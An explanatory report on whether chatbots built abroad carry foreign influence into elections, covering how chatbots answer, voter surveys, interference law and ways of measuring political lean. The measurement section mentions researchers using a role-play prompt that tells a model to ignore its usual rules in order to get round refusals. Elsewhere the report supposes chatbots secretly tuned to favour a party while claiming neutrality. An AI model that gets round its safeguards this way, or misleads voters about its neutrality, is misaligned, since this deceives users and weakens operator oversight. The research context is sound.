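# Whether AI models built abroad are a channel for foreign influence on elections

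## How voters come to use AI models built abroad

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models ("models" for short), which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Training a leading model takes a lot of money and computing power, and most of the firms that do it are in the United States, with China second. People in other countries use the same products, including for political questions. For example, a Dutch voter might ask ChatGPT, an American company's product, which party fits her views.

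Some writers see AI models built abroad as a channel for foreign influence. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, pointed out that American firms own many of the popular chatbots. She argued that the US government could therefore interfere in other countries' elections through orders or legislation, and that most countries lack sovereignty over a growing source of political guidance. Cook (2026), in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms*, raised a similar worry about Chinese models in the United States. How serious either worry is depends partly on how chatbots produce their answers and on how many voters consult them.

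### How a chatbot answers an election question

In 2026 a Los Angeles voter named Mia Taylor photographed her primary ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), a story first printed by the New York Times. Claude declined. Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude gave her voter guides, a description of each race and eventually advice to back the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. An exchange like this depends on decisions by several people.

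The developer starts with pre-training. Its engineers collect a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and run it through the model. At each point, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the one that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough rounds, the weights contain a good deal of what people have written about, say, the Scottish National Party. The developer chooses which sites and languages to include and what to filter out. For ChatGPT and Claude, companies in California make those choices. But Scottish newspapers and bloggers presumably wrote much of the text any model learns from about Scottish politics, so even at this stage it is hard to say how much of an answer is foreign.

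A pre-trained model only continues text. Post-training teaches it to answer questions and to refuse some of them. Staff write rules for good answers, then contractors, who may live in a third country, or other models write and rate sample replies. Further training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Taylor's first refusal probably comes from this stage, since the developers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini train them to avoid political questions that could expose biases. Anthropic says it trains Claude to "treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Somebody at the company has to decide what equal treatment looks like, so a firm's own political judgement shapes the model more directly in post-training than in pre-training.

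The next firm involved is the operator, which offers the chatbot to the public. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally never sees. The operator can use this prompt to send voters to the electoral commission or to keep party names out of the answers, and can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT. But a Dutch broadcaster that built an election helper on an American model would write its own system prompt in the Netherlands, in Dutch.

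Candidates keep making statements after a model's pre-training ends, so many chatbots also search the web. The software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input. The search company ranking those pages is often foreign too, but many of the pages are local. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that the current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed this, and some now exert domestic influence through a foreign product by publishing material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points.

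The model then produces the reply a word or so at a time, with some randomness, from the system prompt, any retrieved pages and the conversation so far. The voter's own wording strongly affects the reply. Taylor, for example, asked a question from a progressive viewpoint and got an answer that suited it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) quotes Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks a chatbot may pick out material that pushes users further in the direction they already lean. The operator may also run a filter that replaces the reply with a stock phrase. Outsiders can see little of this process because, as Batista noted, the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

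The steps in building a chatbot can happen in different countries. Around March 2026 the business news site Quartz reported that Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, and had then added its own training. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, which means others can download, run and alter it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Chinese open-weight models on their clouds. A chatbot assembled this way could combine Chinese pre-training, American post-training and a British system prompt. The usual test calls a model foreign-developed when its developer is based outside the country that is voting. ChatGPT clearly meets that test when a voter in Rotterdam uses it, but the test is hard to apply to a chatbot developed in several countries.

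### How many voters ask

Some pollsters asked people whether they had used AI for election information, others whether they planned to or would consider it, and the shares they report vary with the question. *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026) surveyed adults across the UK, and *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) polled people in Scotland just before the Scottish Parliament election. De León, Votta and colleagues questioned a Dutch panel ahead of the parliamentary election of October 2025. The main sources for the American midterms of November 2026 are *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), from the Pew Research Center; *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the polling centre AP-NORC; and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), from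 Caucus AI.

| Survey | Who and when | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefi and colleagues | 2,137 UK adults, 2026 | Have used AI to help decide whom to vote for | 4.5% |
| Luxton and colleagues | People in Scotland, week before 7 May 2026 | Have used a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for | 7% |
| Van Green | 5,273 US adults, 12–18 October 2026 | Are using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
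| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Labow | Same poll | Have used or plan to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% |
| De León and colleagues | 1,220 Dutch citizens, before the October 2025 election | Are likely to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues | 10% |
| Caucus AI | 1,892 US registered voters, 5–10 May 2026 | Are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
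| Yousefi and colleagues | Same UK survey | Are open to using AI to help decide a future vote | 14.1% |

Pew's 8% covers people seeking any kind of election information, including polling places. According to a local news account of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of those users looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is about 3% of American adults. The breakdown is based on 427 people and has a margin of error of 5.7 points either way, but even at the top of that range the share is below 4%.

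The British 4.5% may be too high. In that sample, 93.1% had ever used a chatbot, whereas a Pew survey from February 2026 found that 49% of American adults currently use one, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The two countries probably don't differ by that much, and an online sample matched only on age, gender and ethnicity can easily include too many keen users of technology. De León and colleagues suspect the figure is too low, since people tend to under-report habits they find embarrassing.

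Some writers who quote these polls misstate whether respondents might use AI, plan to use it or have already used it. Erikson wrote that one in ten Dutch citizens reported planning to use chatbot voting advice, but they had only said they were likely to ask for a broader kind of advice. Cook described AP-NORC's one-fifth as people who plan to use AI, though it includes people who had already used it. Willingness can also be far more common than use. In March 2026, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 48% of Americans aged 30 to 49 were comfortable with a chatbot helping them decide their midterm vote.

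Younger voters are more likely to ask chatbots for help deciding how to vote. In Scotland, 13% of those aged 16 to 24 had done so, and 17.2% of Dutch respondents under 35 thought they were likely to seek advice from a chatbot, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. Use is also growing, at least for politics in general. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 11% of American adults got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024.

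The figures in the table leave out people who see AI text without looking for it. Google often places an AI-written summary above its search results, and 24.6% of the British sample said they got political information that way, more than the 20.3% who named chatbots. Caucus AI found that 62% of American voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, though nobody knows how many of those searches bring up a summary. Local Government Lawyer (2026) reported a poll by the think tank Demos in which 20% of UK adults said they had used "an AI chatbot or AI search" around the May 2026 elections. The inclusion of AI search may explain much of the gap between 20% and 4.5%.

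Dutch voters could already get help choosing a party from voting advice applications such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The voter responds to a list of policy statements, and the application compares the answers with each party's recorded positions by a published method. A chatbot has no fixed list of statements and no published scoring rule. The Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots before the 2025 election and found that they matched voters to parties badly. Many people open StemWijzer or Kieskompas only days before voting. De León and colleagues expect people to use chatbots just as late, which would leave voters little time to check the advice.

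### Whose models they use

The broadest count of chatbot traffic is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND. It uses estimates of monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services. Visits rose from about 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when American services received about 93% of them. The Chinese share jumped from 3% to 13% in the two months after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but fell back to roughly 7% by August. The Chinese share passed 20% in 11 countries, and it grew most in developing countries and those with close ties to Beijing.

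The count omits developers from anywhere else, such as France's Mistral. It also misses phone apps, use through other companies' software and copies that people run on their own machines. The last omission matters most for Chinese models, because so many of them are open-weight. Still, newer surveys are consistent with RAND's findings on which AI services ordinary people use. In the 2026 British sample, 75.9% used ChatGPT, 29.7% Gemini and 27.2% Microsoft's Copilot, all of them American.

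Chinese models appear to be more common inside other companies' products. Quartz cited figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, that gave Chinese models 41% of downloads over the past year. A Stanford brief covering August 2024 to August 2025 put Chinese developers' share at 17.1% and American developers' at 15.8%. The two counts presumably cover different periods and sort models by country in different ways. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly traffic over a year and came close to 30% in some weeks. Downloads don't measure how many voters use a model, however. Programming and technology made up 39% of the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, and no figure shows how many election questions go to Chinese models.

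British and Dutch voters who consult a chatbot nearly always use an American one. American voters mostly use domestic ones, so Pew's 8% is very weak evidence about foreign models. Cook accepts that few Americans use DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen directly, but she is concerned about the applications that developers build on them. She found hardly any research on the answers those applications give voters.

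### The claim in five premises

The claim that foreign-developed models are a channel for foreign influence on elections needs each of the following to hold:

1. Voters rely on these models for guidance about elections.
2. The models lean, in that their answers tilt consistently towards some parties, positions, leaders or countries.
3. The leaning comes from abroad, for instance from the developer's country, government or owner, and not from the voter's own press or the voter's own question.
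4. The leaning changes votes.
5. A change of that kind counts as foreign influence that a state may act against.

Polls, tests and experiments can provide evidence on the first four but cannot settle the fifth, which depends on what makes an influence foreign and what, if anything, makes it wrong. Someone could accept that an American chatbot had changed thousands of Dutch votes and still think the Dutch state had no more reason to act against it than against a Dutch voter's subscription to an American newspaper.

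## What counts as foreign influence on an election

People use "foreign influence" for anything from a newspaper editorial to the hacking of a voter roll, so it helps to separate three terms. Something has a foreign origin if someone abroad made or sent it, whatever its effect. Foreign influence is any effect on an election that traces to a foreign person, firm or state, even if the effect is lawful or unintended. Foreign interference is foreign influence that is wrongful, usually because the people behind it work in secret, deceive, coerce or take orders from a state.

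By these definitions, ChatGPT is of foreign origin in the Netherlands, and it exerts foreign influence if one of its answers changes a single Dutch vote. An American newspaper can exert foreign influence in the same way. The dispute is about interference, which has no common legal definition. *Strengthening International Norms on Cyber Election Interference*, published in the Cambridge International Law Journal, notes that international law never explicitly defines the term and leaves the definition to national laws. Canada's intelligence statute, for instance, ties it to covert and deceptive activity.

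Most laws on the subject, and most arguments about particular cases, depend on some mix of five tests:

1. Is there a foreign principal, meaning a foreign state, firm or person that exercises the influence or gets someone else to exercise it?
2. Does anyone intend to influence politics?
3. Does anyone hide the influence, or hide who is behind it?
4. Does the influence deceive or coerce?
5. Does it target a particular election?

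Passing some of the tests is not always enough. A foreign president who publicly endorses a candidate acts on purpose and has a particular election in mind, but most governments would treat the endorsement as bad manners rather than an offence.

Existing laws combine the tests in different ways. A good case to try on each of them is an American chatbot whose answers slightly favour one Dutch party, though nobody at the company intended this or knows about it.

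### The rule against intervention

The oldest relevant rule applies between states. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contra rebels and its mining of Nicaraguan ports. The International Court of Justice (1986) held that customary international law, the practices states follow because they believe the law obliges them to, forbids one state to intervene in another's affairs. A prohibited intervention must concern something a state may decide freely, such as its choice of political system. It must also involve coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of the wrong. The Court also held that states have no general right to help another country's opposition just because its cause seems worthy.

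Elections clearly belong to the protected area, according to *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations* (Bayer, 2025), an article on political interference by private actors. Coercion is harder to define, because the Nicaragua case involved armed force and the Court had little reason to explain when milder conduct becomes coercive. Lawyers widely accept that tampering with voting systems is coercive, but they disagree about paying for an opposition movement. On one reading that Bayer sets out, an action is coercive if it nullifies or significantly manipulates a state's will in a protected area. A large secret campaign to mislead voters might meet that standard.

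The rule against intervention covers only coercion by a state, and an unintended lean in an AI model is neither coercive nor an act of a state. A company's conduct normally counts as a state's only when the company acts on that state's instructions or under its direction or control. A slightly slanted answer does not force anything on the Netherlands, since voters can ignore it. Even if Washington had ordered the lean, it is doubtful that it would break the rule, because the meaning of coercion is unsettled.

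*The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections Against Foreign Electoral Interference*, published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict in 2020 and signed by more than a hundred lawyers, takes a broader view. It says a state must refrain from cyber operations that have adverse consequences for another country's electoral processes. These processes include any public or private system that gives voters information about candidates and parties, which seems to cover a chatbot. It also says a state should take all feasible measures against a harmful operation on its territory once it knows, or should know, about it. On that view, the US government could have duties towards Dutch voters even if a private group in the United States ran the operation. But the statement is the opinion of a group of lawyers, not a treaty, and it would be odd to call a chatbot's unintended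 political lean an operation.

### American law on spending and on agents

American statutes protect American elections, so the relevant test case would be a Chinese chatbot, such as DeepSeek's, with an unintended bias towards one Senate candidate.

*Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the main ban, bars foreign nationals from giving money or any "other thing of value" in connection with a federal, state or local election. It also bars them from spending money independently to support a candidate. Foreign nationals include foreign governments, companies based abroad and individuals who are neither US nationals nor permanent residents. Unlike the rule against intervention, the ban therefore covers private firms with no link to a state.

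The ban applies even to small sums. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. Kavanaugh (2011) upheld the ban in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, reasoning that a political community may keep the activities of self-government for its members. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in January 2012, according to a summary by the FEC, which enforces federal campaign finance law. But Kavanaugh read the ban on independent spending narrowly, as covering only messages that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat, or that nobody could reasonably interpret in any other way. Foreigners may still spend money arguing about issues.

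DeepSeek's developer, based in Hangzhou, is a foreign national and spends money on every answer its chatbot gives. But U.S. federal law counts spending as an expenditure only if its purpose is to influence an election, and the company pays for a general product that people mostly use for other things. Many slanted answers would also fall outside the law as reasonable attempts to answer the user's question. Canadian law leaves a gap for a different reason. Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* explains that Elections Canada treats online messages as advertising only if placing them has, or would normally have, a cost, so a chatbot's answers on its owner's website generally don't count.

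An American regulation goes a little further than the statute. It bars foreign nationals from taking part in anyone else's decisions about election-related activities, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Its examples concern political money and the running of political committees, so there seems to be only a weak argument that it stops a foreign shareholder from deciding how an American company's chatbot should treat candidates.

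The US *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938* requires agents of foreign principals to disclose their role but does not ban their work. Congress wrote it so that Americans could judge propaganda knowing who was behind it. Agents must register with the Justice Department and put a conspicuous notice on the material they distribute. Foreign principals include governments, parties and ordinary companies. A person is an agent only if they act as the principal's representative or "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal, or of someone the principal largely controls or finances. They must also do political or similar work for the principal. Political activity means anything the person intends, or believes, will influence the public about American policy or a foreign government's interests.

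An American start-up that builds a chatbot on a downloaded Chinese model isn't an agent under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, because it takes no orders from anyone in China. A note in the U.S. Code's title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* records that Congress amended the Act to require activities for foreign interests, not just foreign connections. An American subsidiary of a Chinese developer is a harder case because it represents a foreign company. If its model has an unintended political lean, nobody at the subsidiary means to influence policy or believes the product does. Staff might come to believe it if researchers published convincing evidence of the lean, and belief is enough under the Act. Even then, the subsidiary could probably rely on an exemption for activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest. *Foreign Agents Registration Act Amendments* (U.S. House of Representatives,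 1966) explains that this exemption applies even to political activities.

### British, Australian and European rules

In the UK, the National Security Act 2023 made foreign interference a crime. A prosecutor has to show that a person engaged in prohibited conduct, that the conduct was linked to a foreign power, and that the person intended to cause an "interference effect" or was reckless about causing one. Such effects include interfering with how people take part in politics. Roughly, the link exists when the person acts on behalf of a foreign state and knows or ought to know it, or when the person intends to benefit such a state.

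Prohibited conduct under the *National Security Act 2023* includes anything that is already a crime in the UK, coercion of any kind, and misrepresentation. Misrepresentation includes being untruthful about identity or purpose and presenting true facts in a misleading way. If a foreign ministry had a chatbot tuned to give accurate but one-sided accounts of the British parties, and the operator advertised it as impartial, that could well be an offence. A chatbot's unintended political lean could not be an offence, because no foreign state is involved and nobody knowingly misleads anyone. The recklessness rule could matter if a company learned of a lean and left it in place, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the misrepresentation and the link to a foreign state.

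The government's summary of the *National Security Act 2023* also describes a Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which is meant to make foreign powers' influence on British politics more visible. Since the scheme opened in July 2025, anyone a foreign power directs to influence politics in the UK has had to register the arrangement. An unintended political lean in an AI model falls outside this scheme too, because no foreign power has directed anyone.

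Since 2018, Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme has required people who lobby or campaign on behalf of a foreign principal to register. Its list of principals is much shorter than the American one, covering foreign governments, foreign political organisations, and companies and individuals with close ties to them. Australia's separate crime of foreign interference has a similar list, which includes any organisation that a foreign principal owns, directs or controls, according to *Intentional Foreign Interference by Influencing a Targeted Person* by Sydney Criminal Lawyers. OpenAI would therefore not be a principal in Australia unless the US government controlled it. An unintended political lean in ChatGPT involves neither a principal nor anyone acting for one.

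The European Union's diplomatic service uses a looser category, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), for a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that threatens political processes and is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Both states and private groups can engage in it. The category is mainly used to monitor threats and decide how to respond, so calling something FIMI does not make it a crime. A model's unintended political lean doesn't qualify, because FIMI must be intentional and coordinated.

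In *Guided Intelligence*, a report for the China Media Project, Colville, Yang and colleagues nevertheless discuss Chinese models under the heading of FIMI. They tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models by firms elsewhere, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. They connect this with the Communist Party's declared policy of guiding public opinion. The policy is decent evidence of an intention to shape what Chinese models tell people about Xinjiang or Taiwan, but much weaker evidence of a plan to affect, say, a Swedish election. However, the EU's concept of FIMI doesn't require a particular election as a target, so people who disagree about Chinese FIMI may be applying different tests.

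### From a newspaper endorsement to a government order

The five tests give different results for cases that look similar from the voter's side.

| Case | Foreign principal | Intent | Hidden | Deceives or coerces | Targets an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign newspaper endorses a candidate | Private firm | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A foreign state broadcaster covers the campaign under its own name | State | Often | No | Depends on the coverage | Sometimes |
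| A foreign-owned social network ranks posts | Private firm | Often unknown | Yes | Depends on the ranking | Often unknown |
| A foreign chatbot errs at random | Private firm, as maker only | No | No | Misleads by accident | No |
| A foreign chatbot leans without anyone's intent | Private firm, as maker only | No | Not on purpose | Misleads by accident | No |
| An owner tunes a chatbot to favour a party | Private owner | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the owner presents it as neutral | Yes |
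| A developer tunes a chatbot on a government's order | State | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the developer presents it as neutral | Yes |

The Economist, a London newspaper, endorsed Kamala Harris in the 2024 American presidential election. Its editors intended to influence the election and said so openly, so readers knew who was giving the advice and could discount it. Hardly anyone calls this interference, which suggests that people care less about whether foreigners intend to influence a particular election than about whether they use secrecy and deception.

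A state broadcaster involves a foreign government, and French law shows how a legislature can combine the tests for this case. According to Bayer, a 2018 statute allows the French media regulator to suspend a service that a foreign state controls or influences if the service deliberately broadcasts false information likely to affect the vote. The power begins three months before the month of an election. The statute thus requires foreign state control or influence, intent, deception and a connection with an election. It does not require secrecy, so it can cover a channel that openly displays a foreign government's name.

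Users of a social network see the posts but not the rules that rank them. Before the German federal election of 2025, Elon Musk, who owns the network X, publicly endorsed members of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, much as a newspaper might endorse candidates. Secretly ranking the party's posts higher would be different, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a ranking that only favors posts people click on.

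Outsiders can also exploit a ranking system they don't own. In Romania's 2024 presidential election, a little-known candidate rose to prominence almost entirely through TikTok, helped by new accounts that posted AI-generated material in synchronised waves. The Constitutional Court annulled the election. Bayer attributes the annulment to foreign interference but also writes that the campaign's origin remained unclear. Apparently, a court may act before anyone has firmly identified who was behind the campaign.

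A chatbot that gets parties' positions wrong at random has no political leaning, but it does harm because some people will vote for a party they would otherwise have rejected. A Dutch chatbot with the same error rate would do the same harm, so this is a problem of product quality, whatever the developer's nationality.

An unintended lean gets the same results in the table as random error, even though a consistent lean could shift the outcome of an election and random errors would tend to cancel out. The results match because the tests are mostly about what people did and why, and give little weight to effects. Anyone who thinks a state may act against an unintended lean therefore has to argue from its effects or from a country's right to govern itself, rather than call it interference. The classification can also change over time, because a lean is harder to describe as an accident once the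 developer has seen good evidence of it and decided to leave it in.

Most people would say that an owner who tunes a chatbot to favour a party is interfering, at least if the chatbot claims to be neutral. Yet the rule against intervention, the British offence and the Australian scheme normally apply only when a foreign state or someone close to one is involved. The term FIMI could cover a private owner, but it is only a label. American law is the exception, because a foreign owner who paid engineers to make a chatbot urge Americans to vote for a candidate could be making an illegal expenditure. The owner might also be giving the campaign a "thing of value" if the campaign was involved. Elsewhere, campaign finance laws often regulate the people who receive help. German law stops parties from accepting most donations from outside the European Union, and French law stops candidates from accepting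 money or material help from foreign states and companies. An owner can retune a chatbot without telling the party it favours, and these rules, as Bayer observes, frequently miss help given without the beneficiary's cooperation.

When a government orders the tuning, far more of the law applies. The British offence would cover it if it involved misrepresentation, and anyone in the United States who carried out the order would probably have to register as a foreign agent. Only the rule against intervention may not apply, because it requires coercion. The order would be hard to prove, however, because a slanted answer can look the same whether the slant came from a government's order, an owner's choice or an accident of training. Tests of a chatbot's answers can reveal the slant, but deciding whether it is interference generally takes evidence from inside the company or the government, such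 as an instruction or an employee's testimony.

### Four senses in which a model can be foreign

It is not always clear whether a model is foreign, because the word can refer to the developer that trained the model, the parent model it started from, the computers it runs on, or the operator that offers the chatbot. When a Dutch voter uses ChatGPT, one American company is both the developer and the operator, and there is no parent model from another country. The computers could be in Europe, but few people would call ChatGPT European for that reason.

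NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, is harder to classify as foreign or domestic. Its maker, Zetrix AI Berhad, advertises it as the first large language model to follow Islamic law. Zetrix is a Malaysian company that also runs online services for the Malaysian government. According to Colville and colleagues, it built NurAI on DeepSeek's V3 model with technical help from DeepSeek's staff. For a Malaysian voter, the developer and operator are domestic, but the parent model is Chinese. For an Indonesian voter, all three are foreign, because the developer and operator are Malaysian.

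The Malaysian company Zetrix and an enterprise of the Guangxi provincial government in China set up a joint AI centre at Zetrix's headquarters, and Colville and colleagues report that the project received 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) from Guangxi. This funding doesn't make NurAI a Chinese product, but it gives someone applying the principal test a reason to ask what the province expected in return.

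Abeja, a listed Japanese company, also has government backing, but from Japan. The country's economy ministry gave it 100 million yen in grants to develop new models, and it used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the parent model. Abeja intends its models to work offline in places such as factories and offices, so they would run on the customer's own computers. Only the parent model is foreign. Even so, in one of the tests by Colville and colleagues, Abeja's model produced text naming Alibaba Cloud as its developer.

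The operator can matter even when the developer stays the same. Colville and colleagues asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions on Hugging Face and on Moonshot's own international website. On Hugging Face, where the model had no internet access, its answers closely followed the Chinese government's positions. On Moonshot's website, which searches the web, it gave balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. But the site cut off some answers about Xinjiang partway and displayed a refusal. A European operator who moved the model to European computers would avoid Moonshot's filter but also lose its web search, and the answers might be closer to the Chinese government's positions.

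Which sense of "foreign" is useful depends on the question. The developer and the parent model matter when tracing the source of a lean. The operator can often correct a lean through the system prompt. If the operator has an office in the country, it is also usually the easiest firm for a national regulator to reach. The location of the computers affects which country's police and courts can gain access to them. The usual test is based only on the developer, so it classes NurAI as Malaysian even though its parent model is Chinese.

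Voters often can't find out which of these descriptions fits the chatbot they are using. Colville and colleagues point out that the licences of many Chinese open-weight models let a company build on them without naming them. A domestic firm could therefore give voters answers from a foreign parent model without saying so, perhaps only to avoid advertising a competitor. In that case the firm, rather than a foreign principal, would be hiding the model's origin.

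## How a model's political leaning is measured

Researchers measure a model's political leaning by asking it questions and scoring the answers. They disagree about which questions to ask, who should do the scoring and what score counts as neutral. These choices can make the same model look heavily partisan or nearly balanced.

### Questionnaires and the log-odds score

The simplest method is to ask the model poll questions. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put questions from American surveys to 43 models. One asked whether the model favoured or opposed using the US military to stop illegal border crossings, with five possible answers from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The researchers scored how strongly and how consistently each model's answers matched Democratic or Republican positions. To get round refusals, they used a second prompt that told the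 model to play a character who ignores its usual rules.

Questionnaires make models easy to compare, but few voters ask a chatbot to pick from five options. An answer that a model gives only while role-playing a rule-breaker is even less like what a voter would read. A model that picks "oppose" may also have been almost as likely to pick "favor", and the recorded answer doesn't show this.

With an open-weight model, researchers can see how close the choice was, because they can read the probability of each permitted answer before the model writes anything. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with invented disputes between two countries, asking which had acted more justifiably and labelling the countries A and B. Their score is

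log P(A) − log P(B)

where P(A) is the probability that the model's next word or word fragment is A, and the logarithm is natural. The score is zero if both answers are equally likely and positive if the model favours A.

The parties and numbers in this example are invented. Coalition talks between a Blue party and a Green party have collapsed, and each blames the other. A tester asks a model which party behaved more reasonably, then swaps the order of the options and asks again. The tester also asks which party behaved less reasonably, again in both orders. The last column is the logarithm of Blue's probability minus the logarithm of Green's.

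| Question | Order of options | P(Blue) | P(Green) | Log-odds for Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was more reasonable? | Blue first | 0.72 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| Who was more reasonable? | Green first | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Who was less reasonable? | Blue first | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Who was less reasonable? | Green first | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |

In the first row, where Blue comes first, the model favours Blue by 4 to 1. It shows no preference when Green comes first, so part of the first result came from a tendency to choose the first option. The average log-odds score over both orders is (1.39 + 0) / 2, or about 0.69. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of this score converts it to odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of Blue.

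If the model really prefers Blue, it should name Green when asked which party is less reasonable, so Blue's score on this opposite question should be negative. Blue's average score there is about −0.35. A model that scored 0.69 on both questions would just be naming Blue whichever question it was asked. Reversing the sign of the second average and averaging it with the first gives (0.69 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.52, or odds of about 1.7 to 1. Bladon and Bent also averaged over both orders, but they used the opposite question as a filter. They based their main results on the 31 of their 79 scenarios in which the preferred country flipped most reliably.

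The score can mislead when the model is unlikely to give either answer. In the example, Blue and Green together always have a probability of 0.90. Probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002 would also produce a score of 1.39, even though the model would almost never choose a party. Bladon and Bent therefore checked the sum of the two probabilities. For GLM 4, from the Chinese firm Zhipu, the sum was about three in a hundred million because the model always started its reply with a line break, although the result looked like a refusal. Once they supplied the line break, the sum rose above 0.9. A similar correction for another Chinese model, Yi 1.5, reversed the direction of the shift they were measuring.

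Forced answers can also differ from free ones. Bladon and Bent had seven models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing a country. The direction of the preference stayed the same for six of them, but its strength often changed a lot. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the odds in favour of China fell from about 18:1 to about 2.3:1, and its written choices, which are all a user would see, split almost evenly.

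Testers often can't calculate the score for commercial chatbots because they can't get the probabilities it requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes, for example, that the probabilities were not available for OpenAI's GPT-5. Testers can still ask such a model the same question hundreds of times and count how often it gives each answer.

### Free text and the people or models that rate it

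Voters mostly read a model's answers as paragraphs, so many researchers let the model write freely and have someone rate the text. Human raters' own political views can affect their ratings, and one remedy is to recruit raters from both sides. In the experiment behind Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

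In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) grouped raters by their view on each issue instead of by party, because many people hold a mix of liberal and conservative views. The 7,434 American participants said how far they approved of answers without knowing which model had written them, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side.

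Recruiting thousands of human raters takes time and money, so researchers often use another model instead. But models can misjudge political text. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified far-left text 19.2% of the time and far-right text only 2.0%. Adding a second model as a check helps less than it seems to, because both may have learned the same mistakes. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) warns that a model rater may also share training with the models it rates.

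A less direct method is to ask models to describe political figures. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 figures, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They then averaged the scores of figures with the same political tag, such as support for the European Union. The first prompt is similar to what a curious voter might type, and it doesn't reveal that the model is being tested for political leaning. But the rater is again a model, and a negative description may be accurate. A fair account of a corrupt minister's career would get a low score. Comparing several models on the same figures removes part of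 this problem, since the minister's record is the same for all of them.

### Swapping the party, the country or the voter

Paired prompts differ only in their political side. A tester might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and another defending the Republicans', then compare the depth of argument and the number of caveats. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, and has the model argue for and against each. One score compares the tone of the answers and another compares how much real help they give. Bladon and Bent use disputes to apply the same idea to countries.

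The weak point is the choice of pairs. Obama and Reagan led different governments, so there could be good reasons for a model's descriptions of them to differ. Pairs are even harder to choose in countries with many parties, because a party such as the Dutch Party for the Animals has no obvious opposite.

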